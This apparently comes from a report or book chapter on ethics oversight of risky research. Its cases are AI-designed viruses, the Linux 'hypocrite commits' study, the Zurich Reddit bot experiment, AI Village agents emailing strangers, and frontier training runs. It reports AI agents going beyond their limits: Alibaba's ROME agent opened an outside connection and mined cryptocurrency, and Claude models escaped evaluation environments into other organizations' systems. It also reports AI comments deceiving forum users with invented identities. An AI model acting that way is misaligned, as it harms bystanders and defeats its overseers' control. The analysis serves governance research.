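In September 2025 Samuel King and colleagues at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center in California, reported the first complete AI-designed viral genomes that worked when synthesized. *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* concerns bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The models, from the Evo family, were trained on DNA sequences much as language models are trained on text.

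The researchers started with a small, well-studied virus that infects *E. coli*. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses could kill strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the original virus, so such mixtures might help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

Evo's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data because of the risk of misuse. No federal rule required this precaution or a review of the design work. The NIH Guidelines, however, cover synthetic DNA as soon as someone puts it into cells, so an IBC at an institution under the Guidelines could examine the laboratory stage. It would have little reason for concern about a virus that attacks only bacteria.

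Section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy might have encouraged earlier oversight. The policy defined a biological agent as one that can harm any living organism, and bacteria are living organisms, so Evo could count as a model for designing new agents. The 2026 policy has a similar definition. If its rules had been in force, the researchers would have had to consider whether a virus that overcomes bacterial resistance was "more harmful". Even if it was, the new viruses would not meet the full definition, because they were unlikely to cause serious consequences for society.

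Under the policy, a team could receive federal money to design a more transmissible version of a human virus on a computer, but not to make it.

In March 2025 the National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that no existing AI tool could design a new virus from scratch. Within six months King and colleagues came much closer to doing so, though they worked from a known, relatively simple virus. A policy due for revision only every four years may have trouble keeping up.

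### Where to put the checkpoint

The exception in the 2026 policy in effect postpones review until somebody plans to make the agent. This is reasonable, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. Reviewing designs earlier would also waste effort. About 95% of the bacteriophage designs that King and colleagues tested failed, so a committee asked to judge all the candidates in advance would have spent most of its time on designs that did not work. Computers can also produce thousands of designs, as they did with the toxic molecules, while laboratories make relatively few.

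Making an agent usually requires materials that suppliers can refuse to sell. Most laboratories order DNA from specialized companies, which can check the sequence and the customer. The 2025 order directed OSTP to revise the federal framework for this screening and requires agencies that fund life-science research to ensure that the DNA comes from suppliers that follow the framework. Nextgov reported that in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other technology executives and scientists called on lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA.

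Restricting computation could also push researchers toward more dangerous methods. Some critics of gain-of-function research recommend computer modeling as a safer way to learn the same things, much as animal welfare rules encourage simulation in place of experiments on mice. If a virologist needed the same approval for a simulation as for an experiment with live virus, she would have less reason to choose the simulation.

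The main reply is that a model can spread long before anyone makes what it designs. A university can lock up a virus, but it can't get back the copies of a model it has posted online. The person who makes a dangerous agent may live in another country and never apply for an American grant. Even in the United States, the 2026 policy would not stop a privately funded company from making the agent, though another law, such as the select agent rules, might. Waiting for the physical stage makes most sense if there is a reliable check at that stage, and some people would not face one.

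DNA screening has technical limits as well. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led study, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of the new versions. An update they worked on with the suppliers caught about 97% of the designs most likely to function. The researchers did all this on computers and made none of the proteins.

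This experiment supports arguments both for and against committee review. It shows that screening at the DNA supplier can miss AI designs, and that computational research can find the failure before an attacker does. A slow committee might have delayed the repair. But the study also produced a collection of designs that had evaded screening, the kind of information hazard a committee would want to discuss. The researchers arranged for an outside organization to control access to the sensitive data, so they in effect submitted the sharing of the data, though not the experiment, to review.

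Waiting for the physical stage is reasonable for a single design, because the design will probably fail and somebody still has to make it. Waiting is less reasonable for a powerful design tool, which can give any number of people new designs after its release. A committee could therefore take a middle position, leaving individual computations alone but reviewing the decision to release a model or a dataset. The National Academies held a workshop on the release stage in 2025, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*.

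A 2026 proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels, would intervene even earlier, by restricting some of the data used to train models. Most biological data would stay open. Access would be stricter for the small share most useful for training a model on what makes a pathogen dangerous, such as measurements of how particular mutations affect a virus's ability to spread. Reviewers would not need to predict what each model might do, and the same controls would apply to universities, companies and hobbyists.

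The Evo models provide some evidence about whether this could work. Without training data on viruses that infect humans, they performed poorly on such viruses. But James Black and colleagues (2025) found that further training on publicly available sequences from human viruses could restore some of the missing ability. Restrictions would therefore work best for data that nobody has published yet. They would also affect vaccine researchers, who want to know which mutations matter, as an attacker might.

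Institutions that want to review computational work voluntarily have little guidance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, offers a guide for screening research, but its branch for *in silico* studies is unfinished. A biosafety committee can look up the usual containment for yellow fever virus in a table, but it has no accepted measure of how dangerous a virus-designing model is. It would have to decide for itself how capable a model can be before the risk is too great.

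## Experiments that act on strangers: the Linux patches and autonomous agents

A dangerous design in a computer file can't hurt anyone until someone makes it in a laboratory, but software that sends messages or changes shared code can hurt people directly. It can reach strangers while the experiment is still running, and they may never learn that there was one.

### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

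The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and many of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change to its code by emailing a patch to the maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes in. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could abuse this openness. They used small patches that they called "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a program). Each patch seemed to fix a minor problem but also introduced a bug that was hard for reviewers to notice.

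The researchers did not tell the maintainers about the study and used false identities. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted their paper and later investigated it. In its statement, IEEE S&P (2021), the program committee traced five patches to two Gmail addresses. One was unrelated to the study, and the researchers had sent it from one of those addresses by accident. Another was a valid fix, which the maintainers accepted. The other three contained bugs, and the maintainers rejected them, though not necessarily for that reason.

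The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, probably because it leaves out the accidental one. It also says that none passed review, which conflicts with the program committee's account of the valid patch. In both accounts, no deliberately flawed code entered the kernel.

Three rejected patches are weak evidence that an attacker could get a bug past the reviewers. The program committee found that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims, and that the paper's description of the experiments was misleading in places.

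### A ruling after the fact

Four referees had reviewed the paper favorably and placed it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. Critics objected in November 2020, when the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter. A group of security professionals and academics sent the conference chairs a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, complaining that the researchers appeared to have experimented on human subjects, namely open-source developers.

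Months after Wu and Lu had sent the patches, the chairs asked them to consult their university's IRB. The IRB decided that the study was not human subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The program committee later acknowledged that researchers should get such a decision before they begin. The committee also reviewed what the IRB had received and concluded that the researchers had not described the experiment in enough detail.

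Under the Common Rule, the IRB's finding is hard to defend if it rested on a lack of contact, because Wu and Lu wrote to the maintainers and received replies, which is interaction between investigator and subject. A better argument for the finding is that they did not obtain information *about* the maintainers. On this view, they were studying how a software project checks its code, and the maintainers resembled the mothers in OHRP's example who answer questions only about their babies. But maintainers check code by reading it, and whether one of them overlooks a bug is a fact about how that person works. The program committee debated the question at length without settling it.

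The study's funding probably did not put it outside the Common Rule. In a comment on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, one reader wrote that the National Science Foundation, which follows the rule, had funded the work. If so, the main obstacle to review was the definition of a human subject.

Other readers argued about whether the definition should cover such work. One thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with medical experiments, and asked whether shops would need an ethics committee's approval to vary their prices. A researcher who had complained to the conference replied that wasting people's time without their consent is also a harm, and that the public holds universities to a higher standard than businesses.

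Oakes, a professor who had led IRBs for 20 years, thought it misguided to send them computer science experiments. In Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, he argued that oversight belonged within the university department. A department would at least understand what a kernel patch can do. But Minnesota's computer science department learned the details of the study only on April 21, 2021, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). Departmental oversight would therefore work only if researchers had to show someone their plans before starting.

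IRB review would also not have covered the largest danger, which was that a flaw would reach the people who use Linux. The Common Rule's approval criteria concern risks to subjects, and these users were bystanders. A board could still have asked how the researchers would explain the deception to the maintainers afterward.

### The ban on the university

In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, banned the whole University of Minnesota from contributing because of a misunderstanding. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes LWN's account. Another developer at the university had posted a faulty patch that came from an experimental bug-finding tool, and kernel developers suspected that the deliberate sabotage was continuing.

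The department suspended the research the day it learned of the ban. In a letter of apology that appears in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, Wu and Lu's group wrote that they had hurt the kernel developers by making them "a subject of our research". They did not mean "subject" in its legal sense, which their IRB had declined to apply to the developers.

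Kernel developers then reviewed the university's earlier patches and found that most were honest work. One LWN reader counted 85 reviewers in the final report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. Kees Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, writes that he had tried to correct false assumptions about the motives behind the earlier patches. Dealing with the three flawed patches therefore took far more time than rejecting them, and the incident cast suspicion on colleagues who had nothing to do with the study.

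The program committee planned to vote on retracting the paper, but Wu and Lu withdrew it first. The advisory board recommended a guide to good practice for researchers who work with kernel developers, and internal review of patches. On May 9, Cook thanked Lu for the apology and described plans for mentoring researchers.

The program committee said a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have produced evidence at least as good with much less potential for harm. But volunteers who know they are in an experiment may read code more carefully than usual.

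Authorized deception might avoid this problem. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. As an LWN reader pointed out, somebody senior approves these tests, and employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of using the company's systems. Wu and Lu could have asked the kernel's leaders for permission without warning the individual reviewers. A leader's permission would not have replaced each volunteer's consent, but it would have let someone refuse the experiment or stop a bad patch in time.

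### An ethics committee that could only advise

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee before running an experiment on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. They chose r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the forum has 3.8 million members and that the experiment involved more than 1,700 AI-written comments.

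The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts that posed as ordinary users, including a survivor of sexual assault and a domestic violence counselor. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that researchers read the comments before posting them to make sure none were harmful or unethical. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the language model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

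The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human users, measured by how many led someone to mark a view as changed. The result is hard to interpret because the software could invent whatever life story best suited an argument. A comment posing as the work of an assault survivor may persuade people who would have ignored the same argument without that story.

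If the Common Rule had applied in Switzerland, this study would have been much easier to classify as human subjects research than the Linux study. The researchers communicated with living people and recorded whether those people changed their minds, which is plainly information about them. Software wrote the comments, but people approved them, so the researchers could hardly argue that they had not made the contact.

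The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project in 2024. A university spokeswoman told Vivian Ho (2025) of the *Washington Post* that the project covered the use of AI to reduce political polarization and that the forum experiment was one of its four studies. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. But the university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions are "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

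The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over. In a message reported in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized, but they believed the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also argued that their work could help online communities defend themselves against people who use AI with worse intentions.

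The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The university gave the principal investigator a warning but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish, which may discourage imitators but also means the public learned less from the deception than it might have.

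The Zurich committee recognized the difficulty in advance but had no power to delay the experiment until the researchers made changes. An American IRB would have had that power but might not have used it, given Meyer's argument that a board could legitimately have approved the Facebook study.

### Agents with email accounts

In the Reddit experiment, people approved what the software wrote. In the AI Village, a public project run by the organization Sage, several AI agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers while visitors watch the agents' screens. On December 25, 2025, the goal was to perform random acts of kindness.

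It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the project's own summary, according to which the agents took the goal to mean that they should "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, and Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, complained. Rob Pike, a creator of the Go language, responded angrily in public.

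Willison searched the data behind the project's public record to reconstruct how an agent reached Pike, whom no person had chosen as a recipient. The agent had found Pike's address through a .patch file, a text version of a code change that includes the author's email address. At 18:37 UTC, the agent wrote that it was making progress on its third act of kindness.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village and a director of Sage, acknowledged that Pike's experience had been strongly negative. In Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness*, he defends the project as a way to observe the agents' "proclivities". The organizers added an instruction telling the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI* quotes the organizers admitting that the agents had only recently begun mass emailing and that they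 themselves had not "grappled with what to do about this behavior until now". Any review before the emails went out had evidently not dealt with the problem.

The Common Rule would probably not have required a review, even if a federal agency had funded the project and the work counted as research. One unwanted email is hardly an intervention, since it barely changes the recipient's environment. It may be an interaction, depending on whether the agent's message counts as the investigator's own. An automatically mailed questionnaire would presumably count, because the investigator writes the questions and picks the recipients. The case is weaker when an agent picks both the recipient and the words.

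The words "about whom" would probably exclude the recipients in any case, because Binksmith was studying the agents and so sought information about software. This gives researchers an odd incentive to ignore how their agents affect strangers, since a study that carefully records those effects may need review when one that sends identical emails without recording them may not.

Information about a stranger can also end up in an experiment's records by accident. The AI Village's records contained Pike's address, which identified him but was not private because anyone could find it in a public file. An agent that came across someone's medical history would be a harder case. If the researchers kept the history and used it in their analysis, they might be using identifiable private information, and the person could become a subject without receiving any message.

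In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A person who runs an agent with no plan to produce generalizable knowledge is not doing research under the Common Rule, whatever the agent publishes. If a university team ran the same agent to study its behavior, the work would be research, but the maintainer might still not be a human subject. The Common Rule's definition requires that an investigator obtain information about the person, and an agent publishing something about the maintainer does not by itself meet that requirement.

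### Closed environments and live networks

An agent in a closed test environment could not have sent anything to any of these people. Its emails would have gone to simulated inboxes, and a flawed patch to a copy of the kernel that nobody uses. Such an agent would have to escape its environment before it could do the harm that an agent on a live network can do just by using its tools. The same applies to a model that acts during a training run.

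Researchers sometimes need a live network, because simulated people may not respond as real ones do. They can still limit what an agent does there by letting it read websites but not post on them, giving it only the addresses of people who have agreed to hear from it, or having a person approve each outgoing message.

The AI Village's new instruction is a weaker safeguard than a block on sending mail, because it works only if the agents interpret it correctly, and they had already interpreted "random acts of kindness" badly. Human approval also has limits. The Zurich researchers checked every comment for harmful content, but the users still had not consented to the experiment.

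Containment can also fail. Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. They study malicious software by running it on their own machines and watching it contact the criminals who control it. Even with several layers of protection, the software may infect someone else's computer.

### From human subjects to human harm

That example comes from *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), the fullest attempt to write research ethics for such cases. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supported the work, which grew out of disputes over botnets, networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over. Researchers could learn a lot by infiltrating a botnet, but its computers might belong to hundreds of thousands of different owners, and nobody could ask them all for consent.

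The Menlo group kept the Belmont Report's three principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also extended the first, respect for persons, to people whom research affects but does not target.

The group argued that the Common Rule already applied more broadly than many computer scientists thought. For instance, the environment that a researcher manipulates in an intervention could include a person's computer or an automated home appliance. On this reading, an agent that changes a stranger's files may well have intervened. But the stranger is not a subject unless the researcher also obtains information about her.

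The group therefore proposed that reviewers of computing research ask whether an activity has "human-harming potential", rather than only whether it involves human subjects. Risk would then replace the involvement of human subjects as the trigger for ethics review.

A researcher who follows the Menlo Report first lists everyone with a stake in the work, including users of the systems under study, the companies that run them, society at large, and criminals who might exploit the results. She then compares the likely harms and benefits, changes the design to reduce the harms, and prepares for accidents, for instance by listing people to notify. Under the Menlo Report, she does not have to eliminate all risk. A small chance that malware will escape may be acceptable, given how often computers are infected anyway and what the study could teach.

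In the Linux case, the IEEE program committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects. Under the Menlo principles it did not need to settle this, because it had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of "secondary stakeholders", people whom research affects without studying them directly. It also concluded that Wu and Lu had not balanced risks and benefits properly, since a safer experiment was available.

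The Menlo procedure is harder to apply to autonomous agents. Wu and Lu knew who would receive their patches, but the AI Village's organizers could not have listed Rob Pike as a stakeholder before the agent chose him. They could still have listed "anyone whose email address is public", and the number of people in that group would have been a good reason to restrict outgoing email.

### Objections to the Menlo Report

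The group did not recommend any way to enforce its principles. This was the main complaint of EPIC (2012), a privacy organization, which urged the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to follow federal privacy laws instead of adopting non-binding principles that would give individuals few rights. DHS's *Response to Comments Received for the "The Menlo Report"* (2012) states that the principles were guidance for researchers, not official policy, and did not displace any law. This addresses the concern that DHS was excusing itself from the law, but if a study damages someone's computer, that person still has no remedy under the report.

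Some of the sixteen public comments questioned whether a model from medical and behavioral research suited computing. DHS replied that the Belmont principles already governed behavioral research, some of it online. It accepted that studying malware can pose more than minimal risk to the owners of infected computers, but left open whether contact with a computer, rather than with its owner, is human subjects research.

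The Menlo group warned that ethics boards with little knowledge of computing might wrongly exempt a risky study, and it hoped that well-informed researchers would point out the risks. The board then depends on the researchers it is supposed to check, and in the Linux case the researchers gave their board too little information.

Security researchers have also found the report hard to apply. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 of them in 2025 and 2026 for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Interviewees considered the report not very "actionable" and too closely tied to the problems of its time. DHS has archived the report without replacing it, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*.

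### How security conferences took it up

Conferences eventually gave the principles some force, because they can refuse to publish a paper. Hantke and colleagues examined calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and found that one of them first mentioned ethics in 2013. None named the Menlo Report until IEEE S&P did in 2022, ten years after the report was published and a year after the Linux affair. By 2025, three of the four had named it.

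After the affair, IEEE S&P also announced an ethics committee that could reject papers regardless of their technical merit, even if an IRB had approved the work. But chairs of ethics committees told Hantke and colleagues that in practice their committees question authors and make recommendations, while the program chairs decide. Sometimes the program chairs publish a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics.

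The USENIX Security conference went further in 2025 and required an ethics section in every submission. The requirement surprised many researchers. The conference rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section. Some interviewees feared that stricter rules would encourage people to have a language model write it.

Before that, most security papers contained little or no discussion of ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers published at the four conferences in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839. Many of these contained only proofs or system designs, so the omission may often have been reasonable. Only 36 papers named the Menlo Report, although 251 discussed something corresponding to one of its principles.

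Researchers were much more likely to discuss ethics if their work had human subjects. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. Of the papers without them, only 52 mentioned a review board. Many others described how the researchers had reported security flaws to the affected companies, a long-standing custom in the field that protects outsiders without review by a committee.

Conference review also comes late. The maintainers had read the flawed patches months before any chair asked about ethics, and rejecting a paper cannot restore the time they lost. Rejection can deter later teams, but only those that want to publish at a conference. The AI Village put its agents' work online as it happened, with no referee reviewing it first.

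Some security researchers have proposed earlier checks. One is preregistration, in which a team submits its plan before collecting data, as is common in medicine. Another is early ethics review by Federated Review Boards. Either could have caught the Linux study while Wu and Lu still had time to choose a simulated project. Agent experiments are harder to judge from a plan. The plan for December 25 was only that the agents should be kind, so a reviewer would have learned more from a list of the agents' tools, which included email.

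## The large training run

The experiments on strangers were cheap. Wu and Lu needed little more than two email accounts, and the AI Village used models that other companies had already built. A frontier training run, which produces a model near the limit of what AI can do, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers can complete it without contacting anyone. It can still put people at risk through what the model does during training or what people later do with it.

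### Grok 4 and the existing triggers

xAI's training of Grok 4 did not set off any of the existing reviews, though the rule on human subjects came close. xAI's documentation lists public internet text among the training data, along with data from users and contractors. If a named user had described her illness to a chatbot, that conversation would be identifiable private information, and training on it could make her a human subject. But xAI paid for the work itself, so the Common Rule did not apply.

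An IRB might have had to review the use of those conversations if the Defense Department, which has adopted the rule, had paid for the training. The same work might also have needed review in Maryland, which applies the federal standards regardless of funding. In both cases xAI could probably have avoided review by removing everything that identified the users, which would have left the model about as capable and as dangerous. Removing identifiers might not have been enough if the work had had a medical purpose, because the FDA's rules can require review even when the data are de-identified.

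The Animal Welfare Act applies to private companies, so it would have covered xAI's self-funded work if that work had involved experiments on covered animals, but xAI used none. If a company recorded monkeys' brain activity to obtain training data, a committee would review the recordings but not the training. The Act would cover the model itself only if the legal definition of an animal changed.

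The training involved no recombinant DNA, so the NIH Guidelines did not apply either. But suppose a company trained a model to design enzymes, had a robotic laboratory make each design in bacteria, and used the results to score the model. If the company received NIH money for recombinant DNA research, or if a local law like Cambridge's applied, a biosafety committee might have to approve the laboratory work. The committee could hold up the training by refusing approval, although it would be reviewing only the work with bacteria.

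The select agent program regulates physical pathogens and toxins, so xAI would have had to register only if it had kept one, such as anthrax bacteria for testing whether the model's advice worked.

The July 2026 policy on high-risk biology would not cover a run like Grok 4's either, because such training is probably not life sciences research. The policy would apply if a federally funded university trained a model on the genomes of human viruses and planned to make one of the model's designs.

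With any of these changes, a committee would examine the conversations, the monkeys, the bacteria or the virus, but it would still have no duty to ask whether the finished model could help someone attack a power grid.

### An agent that left its test environment

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained a model called ROME to write and repair software. During part of the training, it attempted programming tasks in closed test environments where it could run commands. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

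The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs contained the commands responsible. In the most serious case, the agent had opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside Alibaba. It had also used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. These actions were neither requested in the tasks nor needed to complete them.

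The matching times and logged commands are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but they don't explain why. The researchers call the actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. But mining didn't help with the programming tasks, so the agent was not simply taking a shortcut. It may have been imitating something in its training data, which included command-line sessions from developer forums.

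Alibaba's own staff made every decision about the incident. A firewall meant for ordinary security raised the alarm, and the team training the model investigated. The team sorted the problems into categories, built new training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job that would be easier to finish by altering protected system files, and trained the model on examples in which an agent chooses the safe option. The researchers also chose to publish their account, without which outsiders might never have learned of the incident.

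An ethics committee could hardly have predicted that the agent would mine cryptocurrency. But it could have asked why a programming exercise needed a connection to the outside world, and blocking outgoing traffic would have worked against both the mining and the remote connection. This does not settle whether Chinese rules required such a review.

The main victim in this case was Alibaba, which lost computing time, but other incidents have affected outsiders, as the AI Village's emails did. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models got outside their environments.

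### Weaknesses in working cryptography

A model can also be dangerous without leaving its test environment if it discovers something that would help an attacker. Cryptography protects payments, passwords and private messages with mathematical problems that an eavesdropper should not be able to solve in a reasonable time. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on December 5, announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models.

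The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before anyone built the models. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government adopted to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

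The companies themselves decided to run the tests. Once they had the results, they told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are withholding their methods. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says members of the administration's AI task force discussed the findings with the companies on December 3 and repeated the government's view that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

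Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

The companies defend such tests by arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that adversaries could make the same discoveries if legitimate researchers slowed down. This is a strong argument for testing the models, since a company that released one without testing might give everyone access to the weakness. It is a weaker argument for letting the companies decide everything else, because the discovery creates a secret that someone could steal, and people in every country depend on the same mathematics. The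 joint statement mentions consulting only one government.

Existing committees were poorly suited to help, because an IRB must disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings and dual-use committees review biology. Cryptographers once had a voluntary system, recommended in 1981 by a study group convened by the American Council on Education, for sending papers to the National Security Agency before publication. But that review came after the research was over, much like the companies' consultation with the government. A committee that met before the tests could not have known the results, but it could have required a plan for handling a dangerous one, including who would learn of it and how it would be stored.

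### How companies review their own models

The leading AI companies have written safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each would require. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" loosely modeled on biosafety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

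Unlike a laboratory working with a known virus, an AI company has to plan for a model that does not exist yet. It can forecast the model's abilities from smaller models and test unfinished versions during training, but some abilities may become clear only at the end. A framework based on capabilities therefore tends to place the main decision after much of the training, when the company has already spent the money and the model's weights can be stolen.

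Anthropic has since moved away from fixed levels. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to do alone. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

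This may be a realistic account of competition, but it protects bystanders less than the original promise did, because Anthropic may now take a risk that it thinks the industry as a whole should not take. The company thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

The thresholds in the policy range from helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons to automating AI research. One way to meet the AI research threshold is for AI to make progress twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI. Anthropic explains "twice" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, which makes a ninefold gain. Two such years would give 9 × 9,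 or an 81-fold gain, so progress at double speed means gaining 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company explained in a securities filing that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two judgments are compatible, but they show how much a threshold depends on who applies it. An outside committee would also have had trouble with the question, but it would not have had a commercial interest in the answer.

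*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, at the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause in releases does not by itself stop training. In an October roadmap, Anthropic had already suggested that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

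Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses unreleased models and a review that takes place before the company's own staff begin to use a model. Anthropic says that since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers assess what the company has written about its risks, but the company does not need their permission to train a model.

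OpenAI's framework has already led it to pause training. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two warning signs. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and began rewriting the framework.

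Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 version of the framework calls for safeguards during the development of a model at this level, not only before its release. Under that framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board oversees them.

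The pause is evidence that a company will sometimes stop expensive work for safety. But it came after the Hugging Face incident, while ethics review is supposed to come before anyone is hurt. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something closer to advance review. The company now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training on scored tasks). Ideally, each document would be a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

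A researcher who submits a plan to an IRB does much the same thing, except that the IRB can reject the plan. OpenAI's guidelines are an early description of good practice and do not set up an independent body with that power. Under the framework, an outside reviewer cannot stop a training run at either company.

### Laws that begin at release

GovAI notes that frameworks like these have served as a basis for legislation, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Most legal duties still begin when a company releases or starts using a model, but a few begin earlier.

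| Measure | Main point at which it applies | Reach into training or internal use | What an outside body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Early notice of very large training runs | Fine the company; restrict or recall the model |
| California SB 53 | Training above a computing threshold, with further duties at release | A published framework that covers internal use; regular risk summaries | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
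| US access framework of June 2026 | Shortly before release | None | Test the model if the company agrees |
| White House Accord | The company's signature | Monitoring during training | Audit the controls, if the company hires the auditor |

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. A university could use the first exclusion for a model it never intends to sell, and a company could use the second while it is still building a product.

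The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. For some high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, a company must get a national authority to approve its test plan before it tests the system outside a laboratory. This is close to ethics review, although in some countries the company may go ahead if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The requirement applies to testing particular uses, not to training a general-purpose model.

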